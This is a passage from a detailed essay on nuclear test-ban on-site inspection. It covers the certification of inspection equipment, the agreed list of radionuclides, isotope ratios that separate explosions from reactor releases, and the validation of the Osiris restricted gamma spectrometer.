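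Neither paragraph requires the Secretariat to certify borrowed equipment before the team uses it. But the inspectors decide what to request, so they can protect themselves fairly well by borrowing vehicles but bringing their own detectors, though they have less choice if their only germanium detector breaks in the third week.

The state may also get an opportunity to tamper with the team's own equipment, either during the check at the border or on the way to the inspection area. The treaty makes approved equipment inviolable, subject to its other provisions, and the rule that team members must be present during the check protects both sides. After the September exercise, Arndt made several practical suggestions:

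- One team member should be responsible for all the equipment at the point of entry.
- A senior member should be present throughout the check.
- Someone should keep the records and manage the breaking and replacing of seals.
- The team should write down whatever procedure it agrees with the state.

The original seals show the inspected state that the equipment has not changed since certification. After officials break those seals to look inside, new ones can show the inspectors that the equipment has not changed since the check. Without the new seals, either side could later blame an awkward result on the other's handling of the equipment.

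Seals do not protect data that has already left the instrument. The 2011 draft therefore required the seismic recorders to add an authentication signature, a code that no longer matches if someone alters the recording. The experts had not yet defined how this should work. A signature cannot reveal interference with the signal before it is recorded, such as heavy trucks driven past a seismometer to drown out the aftershocks.

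### Twenty-five years of drafts

The first session of the Conference could hardly write a technical list from scratch, so the Preparatory Commission has been drafting one in advance. Most of the discussion takes place in Working Group B, its committee on verification. The group began in the late 1990s with the traces a test might leave and worked out what instruments could find them. It accepted specifications for one technique after another, initially only so that the staff could buy equipment for testing and training. A paper of February 2011, which Sweeney reprints, shows how far it had come:

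| Equipment | When Working Group B first accepted specifications |
|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | September 1998 |
| Gamma spectrometry, with low and high resolution | February 1999 |
| Xenon detection | May 1999 |
| Position finding, visual observation, video and still photography | May 2000 |
| Magnetic and gravity mapping | February 2001 |
| Ground-penetrating radar and electrical mapping | June 2001 |
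| Argon-37 detection, multispectral and infrared imaging, resonance seismometry, surveys with artificial seismic waves, drilling | Not yet |

In May 2011, experts met in Baden, near Vienna, to revise the equipment list for the first stage of an inspection. They used a table with six columns, modelled on the list used by the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. They mostly completed the sections on photography, aftershocks, visual observation and position finding. The xenon and argon experts found that the specifications from the 1990s were largely obsolete and that nobody sold the equipment they needed.

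The gamma group was further from finishing. It dropped handheld alpha and beta detectors as impractical and added a spectrometer for detailed measurements in the field. But the experts had no agreed plan for how inspectors would use the instruments, so they treated their specifications as provisional. They marked most of the equipment for environmental sampling "to be determined" and did not discuss how to certify any of it. They strongly recommended further talks on measurement restrictions and the list of radionuclides. States had still not agreed on what gamma spectrometers should be allowed to show, twelve years after Working Group B first accepted specifications for them.

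Several points remained in dispute after the workshop, although the report rarely identifies who held which view. The photography experts could not agree whether to allow lenses outside the range of 24 to 85 millimetres. Some wanted to leave open the use of telephoto lenses for objects out of reach, but these would also let inspectors see further into a restricted-access site. The xenon and argon experts disagreed about the state's right to keep part of each sample, specifically whether the team had to divide the gas where it collected it or could wait until after the measurement. They needed the Preparatory Commission to decide, because the answer affects the design of the equipment.

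The experts also differed over how much the list should say about certification. The photography group wanted to move the columns on certification and calibration into the Secretariat's internal documents. The seismologists left certification blank for the time being but insisted that someone still had to develop the criteria. Where the criteria appear affects who controls them. The Conference has to approve criteria in the list, but the Secretariat could presumably change an internal document without a vote, which would leave an inspected state less sure of what a certificate guarantees.

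By the autumn of 2012, Working Group B had approved a template for the list, including certification criteria, but signatory states had not yet accepted the six-stage certification process. Participants at that year's workshop suggested certifying whole systems rather than individual items. A single certificate might cover a spectrometer together with its computer, software and cables. This would speed up the check at the border and make it easier for the team to replace a faulty cable. However, the state would need to know whether the certificate remained valid after someone replaced the computer.

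The list and the manual are still drafts in 2026, because only the Conference can approve them and it cannot meet until the treaty enters into force. Meanwhile, *OSI Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality* (Nadalut, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Commission's staff made their radiation instruments more robust, updated the procedures and wrote field guides after exercises in 2023 and 2024. The staff considered the instruments, including high-resolution gamma spectrometers, ready for the next large field exercise. This is their assessment of their own equipment, and it covers how well the instruments work in the field, not whether an inspected state would trust them.

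## Which radionuclides inspectors may look for

A spectrometer can hide irrelevant data only if someone has first decided what is relevant. Paragraph 89(b) of the Protocol lets the inspected state limit measurements to the "presence or absence" of relevant radiation, but it names no isotopes. Working Group B's present list dates from 2012. Even with a list, it remains open whether inspectors may learn how much of an isotope is present or only that it is there.

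### How the list grew

In the late 1990s the United States proposed a short list of radionuclides in a paper for the Preparatory Commission. The list contained seven solids (cerium-141, cerium-144, neodymium-147, barium-140, lanthanum-140, zirconium-95 and niobium-95) and five gases (four forms of xenon, and argon-37). *Initial Recommendations for Restricting Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Measurements of Radionuclides for On-Site Inspections*, by Kreek, Buckley and Wild of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (1998), repeats the list. Iodine-131 was not on it, and Kreek and his colleagues mention it only as an industrial isotope that inspectors might confuse with the ones they were looking for.

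The Commission's staff drafted four pages on radioactive indicators for the inspection manual in April 2000, according to the catalogue entry for the UN's *Contribution to the OSI Operational Manual* (2000). Eleven years later, the gamma experts at the Baden workshop were still asking for more talks on the list of radionuclides. A "refined list" followed in January 2012. Caffrey, Egger and colleagues (2015) write in *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System Development* that Working Group B has agreed to restrict gamma measurements to the seventeen isotopes on that list. The half-lives below come from their paper.

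| Radionuclide | Half-life | On the 1998 US list? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99 | 2.7 days | No | Fission in the past few weeks |
| Technetium-99m | 6.0 hours | No | Decay product of molybdenum-99 |
| Tellurium-132 | 3.2 days | No | Fission in the past few weeks; escapes easily |
| Iodine-132 | 2.3 hours | No | Decay product of tellurium-132, with strong peaks |
| Iodine-131 | 8.0 days | No | Fission in the past two or three months; escapes easily |
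| Neodymium-147 | 11.0 days | Yes | Fission in the past few months |
| Barium-140 | 12.8 days | Yes | Fission in the past few months |
| Lanthanum-140 | 1.7 days | Yes | Decay product of barium-140, with a strong peak at 1,596 keV |
| Cerium-141 | 32.5 days | Yes | Helps with dating, alongside cerium-144 |
| Cerium-144 | 285 days | Yes | Still measurable after two years |
| Praseodymium-144 | 17 minutes | As part of cerium-144 | Decay product of cerium-144 |
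| Zirconium-95 | 64.0 days | Yes | Dating, with niobium-95 |
| Niobium-95 | 35.0 days | Yes | Decay product of zirconium-95 |
| Ruthenium-103 | 39.3 days | No | May help tell a reactor from an explosion |
| Rhodium-106 | 30 seconds | No | Stands in for its parent, ruthenium-106 (374 days) |
| Caesium-134 | 2.1 years | No | Points towards a reactor |
| Caesium-137 | 30.1 years | No | Reference for caesium-134 |

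Inspectors can find isotopes with half-lives of minutes or seconds because longer-lived parent isotopes keep producing them. Rhodium-106, for example, remains present as long as its parent, ruthenium-106, does. Ruthenium-106 emits no gamma rays, so inspectors can detect it through the gamma rays from rhodium-106.

Ten of the seventeen radionuclides are new since 1998, although one of them, praseodymium-144, was already covered because the American scientists had counted its gamma rays under cerium-144. Several of the others make sense for an underground test because they are isotopes of iodine, tellurium and caesium. These elements are volatile, so they are more likely to reach the surface than zirconium or cerium, which condense at high temperatures and tend to stay in the rock.

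Burnett, Mueller and Milbrath (2017) simulated four kinds of detector in *Evaluation of gamma-spectrometry equipment for on-site inspection*. Only the germanium detector could distinguish the isotopes a week and a year after an explosion.

### Why the gases have their own instruments

Xenon is chemically inert and seeps up through cracks in the rock, so it may be the only thing that escapes from a well-sealed test. Inspectors collect air or soil gas and extract the xenon. They measure it with a form of coincidence counting that records a gamma ray or X-ray only when an electron from the same decay arrives at almost the same moment. Argon-37 gives off no useful gamma rays, so it needs a separate measurement.

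Kreek and colleagues saw no need to restrict the xenon measurement, because purifying the xenon will probably remove anything else that could be observed. Dust from an enrichment plant, for example, would not get through. The xenon might still show that a reactor or a medical isotope plant was running nearby, but a state can rarely keep that secret.

The list of gases has become shorter. The 2012 version, shown in Aviv (2017), *A method for applying measurement restrictions in a HPGe detector*, includes argon-37 and three forms of xenon, but not xenon-135, which has a half-life of nine hours. If inspectors started work nine days after an explosion, less than a ten-millionth of the xenon-135 would remain.

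Argon-37 is particularly useful because reactors release hardly any. It forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Cosmic rays also make a little in ordinary soil, so inspectors have to know the normal level.

### Telling an explosion from a reactor

According to Kreek and colleagues, reactors produce and release virtually all the other isotopes on the American list. A reactor accident or a reprocessing plant could therefore leave the same isotopes in the soil as a bomb, and hospitals use iodine-131 and technetium-99m. The proportions differ, however, because an explosion creates its fission products in an instant, while in a reactor they build up over months or years. In a reactor, the short-lived isotopes decay almost as fast as they form, so the ratio of long-lived to short-lived isotopes rises.

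Inspectors express these proportions as activity ratios. The activity of an isotope is the number of its nuclei that decay each second, in becquerels.

In *Comparison of radionuclide ratios in atmospheric nuclear explosions and nuclear releases*, Friese, Kephart and Lucas (2012) tested how well such ratios work on real debris. They compared data from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents with data from two nuclear explosions, the 1968 American cratering experiment Buggy in Nevada and a 1976 Chinese atmospheric test. They corrected every ratio for radioactive decay since the event.

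Most of the ratios could not be used to distinguish accidents from explosions. The ratio of iodine-131 to tellurium-132 varied by a factor of about a hundred because the two elements behave differently in the environment, and this variation hid any difference in origin. The ratio of molybdenum to cerium varied only about fivefold but was no better for distinguishing a bomb from Chernobyl.

Two isotopes of the same element are a better choice, because weather and soil affect both in the same way. The ratio of ruthenium-106 to ruthenium-103 was lower at Buggy than at Chernobyl, as expected, but the difference was small and hard to measure. The ratio of cerium-144 to cerium-141 should likewise have been higher at Chernobyl than in the Chinese test, but the two ratios were similar. With so few events, these results are hard to interpret.

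### What caesium-134 adds

Caesium gave the clearest separation between accidents and explosions, about a factor of ten. The accident samples contained caesium-134, but in the explosion samples it was below the detection limit, so Friese and colleagues had to use that limit in place of a measured value.

Fission produces almost no caesium-134 directly. Fission fragments have too many neutrons, and they decay step by step into other elements of the same mass number until they reach a stable isotope. At mass 134 the chain stops at xenon-134, one step short of caesium-134. Reactors make caesium-134 because fission also yields stable caesium-133, which stays in the fuel and can capture a neutron. An explosion ends too quickly for much of this to happen.

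Caesium-134 is therefore on the list mainly because it can help show that radioactive caesium came from a reactor rather than a nuclear explosion. Caffrey and colleagues measured a sample of reactor fuel two years after irradiation and found about 0.8 becquerels of caesium-134 for every becquerel of caesium-137. Correcting for decay gives a ratio of about 1.5 when the fuel left the reactor.

The comparison is less clear in soil because fallout from old tests has left caesium-137 almost everywhere. Warren and Milbrath (2017), in *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Information Barrier Testing*, assumed 200 picocuries per kilogram in their simulated soil, or about 7.4 becquerels. If a reactor release added one becquerel of each caesium isotope to a kilogram of this soil, the ratio would fall from 1 in the release to 1/8.4, or about 0.12, in the soil. An analyst who forgot to subtract the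 old fallout could mistake the release for something more like an explosion.

Medical isotope production is harder to distinguish from a nuclear explosion because plants that make molybdenum-99 irradiate uranium for only days at a time, too briefly for much caesium-134 to build up. Friese and colleagues wanted to add this source, along with many more explosions, to the comparison before drawing firm conclusions.

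### The zirconium clock

Ratios can also date the debris. An explosion creates zirconium-95 but almost no niobium-95. Each zirconium nucleus that decays then becomes a niobium nucleus, which decays in turn, so the ratio of niobium to zirconium rises steadily from zero. With *t* for the time since the explosion, the activity ratio is

*R* = [λNb / (λNb − λZr)] × [1 − e^(−(λNb − λZr)*t*)]

where λ is the decay constant, the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life. Half-lives of 64.02 days for zirconium and 34.97 days for niobium give constants of 0.01083 and 0.01982 per day. The formula then becomes *R* = 2.204 × [1 − e^(−0.00899*t*)], with *t* in days.

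| Days since the explosion | Niobium-95/zirconium-95 activity | Age an analyst would calculate if the ratio were wrong by up to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 9.5 to 10.5 days |
| 30 | 0.52 | 28 to 32 days |
| 100 | 1.31 | 92 to 108 days |
| 365 | 2.12 | 273 days or more, with no upper limit |

The clock works well for the first few months. After a year, the ratio is so close to its ceiling of 2.2 that a small error in measuring it makes the result almost useless. The two main peaks are only 9 keV apart, so the detector and the soil affect both almost equally and distort the ratio very little.

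The calculation assumes that there was no niobium at the start. In a reactor that has run steadily for a year or more, however, zirconium and niobium have roughly equal activities. If some of that fuel escaped, the formula would always overstate the time since the accident by 67 days. Inspectors who already have a date from the seismometers can use this error to distinguish reactor fuel from explosion debris. Thirty days after the tremor, debris from an explosion should appear to be 30 days old, and fuel from such a reactor should appear to be 97 days old.

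Other pairs of radionuclides are useful over other periods. The ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140 is within about 4 per cent of its final value after nine days, so most inspection teams would arrive too late to use it. The ratio of cerium-141 to cerium-144 halves roughly every 37 days, but an analyst must know or estimate the starting ratio to date debris with it.

A larger problem is that the zirconium may never reach the surface. Buggy broke through the ground by design, yet the Buggy data that Friese and colleagues used contain neither zirconium-95 nor niobium-95. Warren and Milbrath left both out of their model of a weak underground release, and in their gas-only release a gamma spectrometer could find only iodine-131 and caesium-137 (with its short-lived decay product). In that case inspectors could not use the solids to date the explosion and would depend heavily on xenon and argon.

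### From the first weeks to two years

Caffrey and colleagues expect that an inspection could take place within a few weeks of a suspicious event or as much as two years later. By then the useful isotopes are quite different, as the share of each one's original activity shows:

| Radionuclide | After 2 weeks | After 100 days | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellurium-132 | 5% | None | None | None |
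| Iodine-131 | 30% | 0.02% | None | None |
| Barium-140 | 47% | 0.4% | None | None |
| Cerium-141 | 74% | 12% | 0.04% | None |
| Zirconium-95 | 86% | 34% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Cerium-144 | 97% | 78% | 41% | 17% |
| Ruthenium-106 | 97% | 83% | 51% | 26% |
| Caesium-137 | Over 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Iodine, tellurium, barium and lanthanum dominate the spectrum at first, followed after three or four months by zirconium-95, niobium-95 and cerium-141. Caffrey and colleagues name cerium-144 and ruthenium-106 (through their decay products) and caesium-134 as the strongest sources after about a year. The caesium-134 finding applies to the reactor fuel they measured but not to an explosion, where Friese and colleagues could not detect it.

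So a team that arrived two years after a test would have few isotopes to work with. Cerium-144 or ruthenium-106 would show that fission had occurred within the past several years, and a lack of caesium-134 would suggest that the source was not a reactor. But inspectors could no longer match the debris to the day of a particular tremor.

### Presence or absence

All of this depends on amounts, which paragraph 89(b) may allow the inspected state to withhold. On a narrow reading, the state may limit the results to whether each isotope is present. The wording supports this reading because the paragraph refers to restricting "measurements of radionuclide activity", and activity is a measure of amount. Aviv, of Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Centre, also describes the purpose of the measurements as determining whether certain radionuclides are present.

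On a broader reading, the ratios between isotopes are relevant too. The inspection is meant to find out whether a nuclear explosion took place, and the presence of isotopes that a reactor can also produce does not answer that question. Warren and Milbrath take this view and argue that even an instrument that hides most of its data must measure quantities, because inspectors otherwise cannot determine where fission products came from.

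Suppose that thirty days after a tremor the spectrometer detects iodine-131, barium-140, zirconium-95, niobium-95 and caesium-137 in the soil, but no caesium-134. If it reports only whether each isotope is present, the team can still conclude that fission took place in the past two or three months. The team can also map where the isotopes are detected and return later to see which are no longer detectable. It cannot date the fission more precisely from the ratio of niobium-95 to zirconium-95, because that requires measuring how much of each is present. Detecting caesium-137 is not evidence of a recent test, because the soil would contain it anyway.

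The missing caesium-134 is also much harder to interpret without amounts. Suppose the spectrometer detects only peaks of 50 counts or more. If the caesium-137 peak contains 5,000 counts, almost all from the new debris, the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 must be below 0.01, which rules out fuel like the sample from Idaho. If the caesium-137 peak contains only 60 counts, the ratio could be as high as 0.7 without the caesium-134 showing. In both cases, a yes-or-no result would show only that caesium-137 was detected and caesium-134 was not.

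If the team knew the amount of each radionuclide, it could report that the debris is about 30 days old, which matches the date of the tremor, and that it contains too little caesium-134 to have come from ordinary reactor fuel. This would be strong evidence of a test, especially if the team also detected aftershocks and xenon.

The narrow reading probably fits the words better, but it defeats much of the purpose of the measurement. Designers of restricted spectrometers have tended toward the broader reading. Aviv's method preserves the size of the permitted peaks, and the American software can display a caesium ratio. Paragraph 89(b) also allows the state to restrict measurements but doesn't require it to, so a state that wants to clear its name can let inspectors see the amounts. If it allows only yes-or-no results, it still has a duty to seek alternative means.

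An innocent state might have a reason to withhold the caesium ratio, because it indicates how long fuel spent in a reactor, which may be a military secret. Both isotopes are on the list of radionuclides inspectors may look for. As a compromise, the software could report only whether a ratio falls within the range expected from an explosion on a given date. That would answer the inspectors' question without disclosing the ratio itself. Both sides would first have to agree on the range, and the evidence from Friese and colleagues is too thin to set one with much confidence.

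### What the list leaves out

The sensor network is allowed to use far more isotopes than the inspectors are. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: relevant radionuclides* (De Geer, 2001) defines 96 for the network: 51 fission products, 41 isotopes that form when neutrons strike other material, and four that are either residues of the nuclear fuel or added tracers. Hoffman and colleagues (2024) describe a detection on the network's air filters that might have led to an inspection request if the treaty had been in force. If inspectors followed up such a detection, some of the isotopes behind the request might not be on their own list.

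Uranium, plutonium and americium are the most obvious omissions. A bomb fissions only part of its fuel and scatters the rest (the Nagasaki bomb fissioned less than a fifth of its plutonium). Fresh plutonium in a cavity would suggest a violation, and its isotopes could reveal something about the bomb's design, which is why a state would want to hide it. But leaving plutonium out hurts inspections less than it might seem, because finding it would not prove a violation. Old test sites already contain plutonium, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion also use it.

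The loss of activation products may be more serious. Neutrons from an underground explosion make some ordinary elements in the rock radioactive, which a distant reactor accident would not do. Cobalt-60 and europium-152 can form this way, though both have other sources, and neither is on the list. Argon-37 partly makes up for this loss because it also forms when neutrons hit the rock. At sea, however, isotopes formed by activation in the water may interfere with measuring the listed ones, according to *Radionuclide observables of underwater nuclear explosive tests* (2018).

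Several other fission products could help. Antimony-125 has a half-life of nearly three years, so it would still be present after most of the listed radionuclides had decayed. Caesium-136 indicates a reactor, as caesium-134 does, but it decays within months. Caesium-135 would last indefinitely. Staeger (2023) explains that a reactor's neutrons destroy much of the xenon-135 from which caesium-135 forms, while most of that xenon survives an explosion. The ratio of caesium-135 to caesium-137 can therefore show whether the caesium came from a reactor or an explosion. Caesium-135 emits no gamma rays, so a laboratory would need to analyse a sample by other means.

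The list also omits the potassium, thorium and uranium found in ordinary soil, and the sources technicians use for calibration. Warren and Milbrath report that because of these omissions, restricted detectors the Commission's staff bought from commercial suppliers had trouble identifying isotopes correctly. In the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, handheld instruments misidentified caesium-137 as iodine-132, whose main peak is only 6 keV away. A restricted spectrometer therefore has to identify many more isotopes than the seventeen it is allowed to report.

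## Spectrometers that analyse everything and display only the agreed part

Kreek and colleagues described two ways to build such a spectrometer in 1998. It can record and analyse the whole spectrum but report only the agreed radionuclides, or it can discard everything outside chosen energy windows before the analysis begins. They recommended analysing the whole spectrum because the results are more reliable. However, this puts the inspected state's secrets inside the instrument, at least while the measurement lasts. Osiris, a prototype that three American national laboratories began developing in 2012, analyses the whole spectrum and reports only the agreed radionuclides.

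### Why analyse the whole spectrum

Many isotopes emit gamma rays of nearly the same energy. A peak near 80 keV, for example, could come from at least five of them:

| Radionuclide | Peak near 80 keV | Other peaks that would confirm it (keV) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerium-144 | 80.1 | 133.5, 696.5 |
| Iodine-131 | 80.2 | 364.5, 637.0 |
| Barium-133, an industrial source | 81.0 | 302.8, 355.9 |
| Xenon-133 | 81.0 | 160.6 |
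| Thorium-231, a decay product of uranium-235 | 81.2 | 84.2, 143.8, 163.4, 185.7 |

An analyst who has the whole spectrum can confirm an isotope by finding its other peaks and checking their relative sizes. In a hypothetical printout, Kreek and colleagues use 23 peaks to identify barium-140 and lanthanum-140. A spectrometer with energy windows can use only the peaks inside them. To rule out thorium-231 as the source of an 80 keV peak, it would need a window around one of thorium-231's other peaks, and that window would reveal the uranium the state wanted to hide.

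Energy windows also make peaks harder to measure, because the software estimates the background beneath a peak from the counts on either side, and a narrow window leaves few of those. The best peak to use can also vary by location. Near a strong source, the Compton continuum may hide the low-energy peaks, and the higher-energy peaks an analyst would use instead may fall outside the fixed windows. In 1998, Kreek and colleagues knew of no commercial product that could limit a spectrum to many separate windows and prove that nobody had changed them.

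Their last argument was political. A finding that a state has tested a bomb has to withstand every challenge, and they thought results from a full analysis would be much easier to defend. Being able to defend the results matters most to the inspectors, but a state that cares mainly about secrecy might accept less reliable results in exchange for an instrument that never holds the full spectrum.

### The "transparent black box"

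To reassure such a state, Kreek and colleagues proposed a "transparent black box". Both sides could examine how it works, but they could get only the agreed results from it.

The computer would start from a CD-ROM and have nowhere to store data permanently. Its start-up chip would also be impossible to rewrite electronically. The operating system would not copy the contents of memory to a disk, as ordinary computers do when memory runs short. Users would be unable to leave the measurement program or start another one. The program would be written clearly so that experts from both sides could read it. After each measurement, it would erase the data and leave only a printed report, perhaps with a code calculated from the report's contents to expose any later changes.

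A filtered power supply and radio shielding would stop data leaking out through the cable or the air. Both sides would inspect the hardware and put their own seals on it. Livermore had already built a similar instrument to help US customs officers identify radioactive cargo, and it neither displayed nor saved the spectrum.

These measures would make it much harder to smuggle a spectrum out, but the inspected state would still have to check that the disc in the drive contained the program its experts had read.

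### Calibrating without a visible spectrum

Osiris was developed from an instrument that Idaho National Laboratory had built to identify the contents of chemical munitions. That instrument's software could already hide spectra from its users. The first version of Osiris combined a rugged laptop with a battery-powered germanium detector cooled by a small refrigerator.

A germanium spectrometer sorts electrical pulses by size into numbered channels. The first version of Osiris had 8,192 channels. Normally an operator matches channels to energies by recognising the peaks of a calibration source on the screen. An Osiris operator cannot do this because the instrument hides the calibration spectrum, which may also contain peaks from sensitive material nearby.

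Caffrey and colleagues explain how the software calibrates the spectrometer instead. It first adjusts the amplifier until a known peak appears in roughly the right channel, so that each channel covers about 0.366 keV. The operator then places a small europium-152 source in front of the detector, usually for 100 seconds. Europium-152 has a dozen useful peaks between 122 and 1,408 keV. The software can find peaks in the spectrum, but it still has to match them to the known europium-152 peaks.

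It does this by trial and error. It guesses which two peaks are europium's at 122 and 1,408 keV, and draws a straight line through the two points. If the slope is far from 0.366 keV per channel, it rejects the guess. Otherwise, it uses the line to predict the channels of the other europium peaks and counts how many it finds there. After trying every plausible pair, it keeps the pair with the most matches.

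In a test in June 2015, the correct pair was channel 332.58 for 121.78 keV and channel 3,853.79 for 1,408.02 keV. The line through these points has a slope of 0.3653 keV per channel and puts europium's 344.28 keV peak at channel 941.7, and the software found a peak at 941.8. It matched 13 peaks in all, including one from natural thallium-208, and the final calibration was correct to within 0.15 keV for each. The operator saw only the expected calibration peaks, without the Compton continuum or any other peaks.

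Osiris depends heavily on accurate energy calibration. A calibration that was 0.9 per cent too high would move caesium-137's peak from 661.7 to 667.7 keV, where iodine-132 has its strongest peak. The software would report iodine-132, which indicates fission in the past few weeks, even though the soil contained only caesium from last century's nuclear tests. Someone who could see the spectrum would soon notice the error, because the natural potassium peak would have moved from 1,461 to 1,474 keV and iodine-132's second peak, at 773 keV, would be missing. An Osiris user might notice only that the bar for potassium had disappeared.

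The calibration seems stable enough to make such an error unlikely. *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System-Integration and Field-Testing Report* (Caffrey, Alston and colleagues, 2018) reports that the calibration stayed within about 0.11 keV during month-long outdoor tests in an Idaho winter and a Washington State summer. In a climate chamber, it moved by about 0.2 keV between −12 and 50 degrees Celsius. An error of 6 keV would probably come from a fault or a failed calibration rather than the weather.

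### From peaks to bars

During a measurement, Osiris reanalyses the spectrum every ten seconds. To find peaks, it moves along the spectrum and compares the counts in a strip about as wide as a peak with the counts on either side. Subtracting the side counts cancels out a flat background and leaves an excess where there is a peak. The software also checks the main energies of the seventeen relevant radionuclides where this search found no peak, so it has a measured value for each of them, even if that value is close to zero.

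Osiris then fits a bell-shaped curve to each peak and a smooth background beneath it. It fits overlapping peaks together, and in one example it separated peaks at 662, 668 and 671 keV. It counts a peak as detected if the peak's area above the background is at least three times the uncertainty in the background. With 400 background counts under a peak, the uncertainty is about 20 counts (the square root of 400), so the peak needs at least 60 counts.

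The software identifies isotopes by looking up the energies of their peaks. For each relevant radionuclide, it uses one peak, usually the strongest, that others are unlikely to interfere with. Rhodium-106 has its strongest peak at 511.9 keV, very close to one at 511.0 keV that appears in nearly every spectrum, so Osiris uses rhodium's peak at 621.9 keV instead. But iodine-132 has a peak at 621.2 keV, so the software does not report rhodium-106 if it finds strong iodine-132 peaks. The rhodium bar might therefore stay empty in the first weeks after an explosion even though rhodium was present.

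Osiris analyses the whole spectrum, including isotopes such as americium-241 that inspectors are not allowed to look for. The data filter then passes only the permitted results to the screen. The user sees a bar for each of the seventeen radionuclides, whose height depends on the size of its selected peak, and a few bars for natural radioactivity that show the detector is working. Clicking on a radionuclide shows its peak energies, areas and uncertainties, and for caesium the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137.

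Analysing the whole spectrum should also help with the uranium dust that can be mistaken for niobium-95. The software could check for uranium's peak at 1,001 keV and correct the niobium result without displaying the uranium. The Osiris reports describe such a check for rhodium but not for uranium.

### What the test scores measure

No suitable spectra from real nuclear explosions seem to exist. Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton (2019), in *Osiris Validation & Verification Report*, point out that most countries, including the United States, stopped atmospheric testing in 1963, before germanium detectors existed. Two of the laboratories therefore produced synthetic spectra. They used real measurements where possible but often needed computer simulations, according to Warren and Milbrath (2017) in *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Measurement Restriction Testing*.

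The spectra represent nine scenarios. Four are violations of the treaty:

- a strong release from an underground explosion, measured weeks later
- a weak release, measured after one or two weeks
- a weak release, measured after one or two years
- a release of gas alone

The other five are an old test site, accidents like those at Fukushima and Chernobyl, waste from reprocessing, and waste from producing medical or industrial isotopes. The 2015 report says the synthetic set has 130 spectra in one place and 100 in another. By then the developers had tested Osiris on 107 spectra, apparently 100 synthetic ones and seven from irradiated reactor fuel.

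An experienced analyst examined each spectrum with a program called Gauss XI, Osiris analysed it automatically, and a third program compared the results:

| | Found by the analyst and by Osiris | Not found by the analyst but reported by Osiris |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant radionuclides | 98.1% | 3.8% |
| Other fission products | 86.5% | 5.1% |
| Natural background | 83.5% | 10.3% |

The percentages in the middle column are shares of what the analyst found, and those in the right column are shares of what the analyst did not find. For the relevant radionuclides, Osiris therefore missed 1.9 per cent of those the analyst found and agreed that 96.2 per cent of the rest were absent. The two peak areas were within 5 per cent of each other in 90.8 per cent of cases.

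These scores measure how often Osiris agreed with the analyst, not how often it was right. Gauss XI and Osiris use the same code to search for peaks, choose the regions to analyse and fit the curves. If that code overlooked a weak peak, both might miss it, and the miss would count as a correct absence. Osiris also took its energy calibration for each spectrum from the analyst's work, so the scores don't measure how well it calibrates itself. For the synthetic spectra, the developers could have compared the results with the isotopes that the two laboratories had put in, but the 2015 report does not give such a score.

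Later comparisons with GammaVision, a commercial program with its own analysis methods, are more informative. On the synthetic spectra, the peak areas from Osiris averaged 0.969 times those from GammaVision, with a standard deviation of 0.077, counting only peaks that both programs found. In a simulated Chernobyl-type accident, Osiris reported thirteen relevant radionuclides and GammaVision listed eight of them. The other five were barium-140, lanthanum-140, cerium-144, zirconium-95 and niobium-95. A damaged reactor core would release all five, so these extra identifications were probably correct.

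Osiris detected technetium-99m in the same spectrum but missed its parent, molybdenum-99, because the parent's peak was only 2.6 times the uncertainty, below the required three. An inspector who saw technetium without molybdenum might wrongly suspect that the technetium came from a hospital.

### Barium and iodine that could not be there

One of the fuel samples had been out of the reactor for 24 months. In its list of peaks for this sample, Osiris labels one at 423.7 keV as barium-140 and one at 671.4 keV as iodine-132. Neither label can be right, because barium-140 goes through 57 half-lives in two years, and iodine-132's parent, tellurium-132, decays even faster.

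The analyst's list attributes the peak near 671 keV to antimony-125, which emits at the same energy and lasts for years. Yet the comparison program counted iodine-132 as correctly identified, because both analyses had found a peak there. It did the same for barium, which the analyst had also mislabelled.

The mistakes did not reach the bar chart because Osiris uses other peaks for its display. For barium-140 it uses the peak at 537 keV, where the isotope emits about eight times as many gamma rays as at 423.7 keV. The supposed barium peak contained about 4,700 counts, so real barium would have produced roughly 30,000 at 537 keV, even allowing for the detector's lower efficiency there. Osiris found no peak at that energy, and none at 667.7 keV, where it looks for iodine-132.

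According to the 2019 report, the display for this sample should show only cerium-144, praseodymium-144, caesium-134, caesium-137, rhodium-106, zirconium-95 and niobium-95. All seven are plausible. The sample supports analysing the whole spectrum, because a spectrometer with a window around 423.7 keV and none around 537 keV could not have ruled out barium.

### How often would Osiris raise a false alarm?

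Osiris looks for seventeen radionuclides in every spectrum, so even a false-positive rate of 3.8 per cent can lead to frequent false identifications. Suppose that none of the seventeen is present and that each has the same, independent chance of being identified by mistake. Osiris would then make 17 × 0.038, or about 0.65, false identifications per spectrum on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.962^17, or about 48 per cent.

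The true figure for clean soil is probably lower. Random variation in the counts alone would make a nonexistent peak pass the threshold only about 0.13 per cent of the time, or roughly a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm per spectrum. Most of the false positives in the tests must therefore have had other causes. Peaks from other isotopes are an obvious one, and clean soil has fewer of those than reactor fuel. Some false positives may have been real but weak peaks that Osiris detected and that fell just below the analyst's threshold. The scores may also include mislabelled peaks that the display would have ignored, like those from the fuel sample.

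The seventeen chances of a false identification are also neither equal nor independent. Iodine-132 has a peak close to that of caesium-137, which is in most soils, whereas lanthanum-140's main peak, at 1,596 keV, has little near it. A calibration error would shift every peak at once, so false identifications might occur in groups. If the average rate stayed the same, more spectra would then have no false identifications.

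Even a false-alarm rate well below 48 per cent would matter, because inspectors would take many measurements and might find only a few traces of a test. They could repeat a measurement for longer, which would help if the false alarm came from random variation but not if another isotope had caused it. They could also check whether the results are consistent. For example, a result showing zirconium-95 without niobium-95 a month after an explosion would be suspect.

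### Where the full spectrum goes

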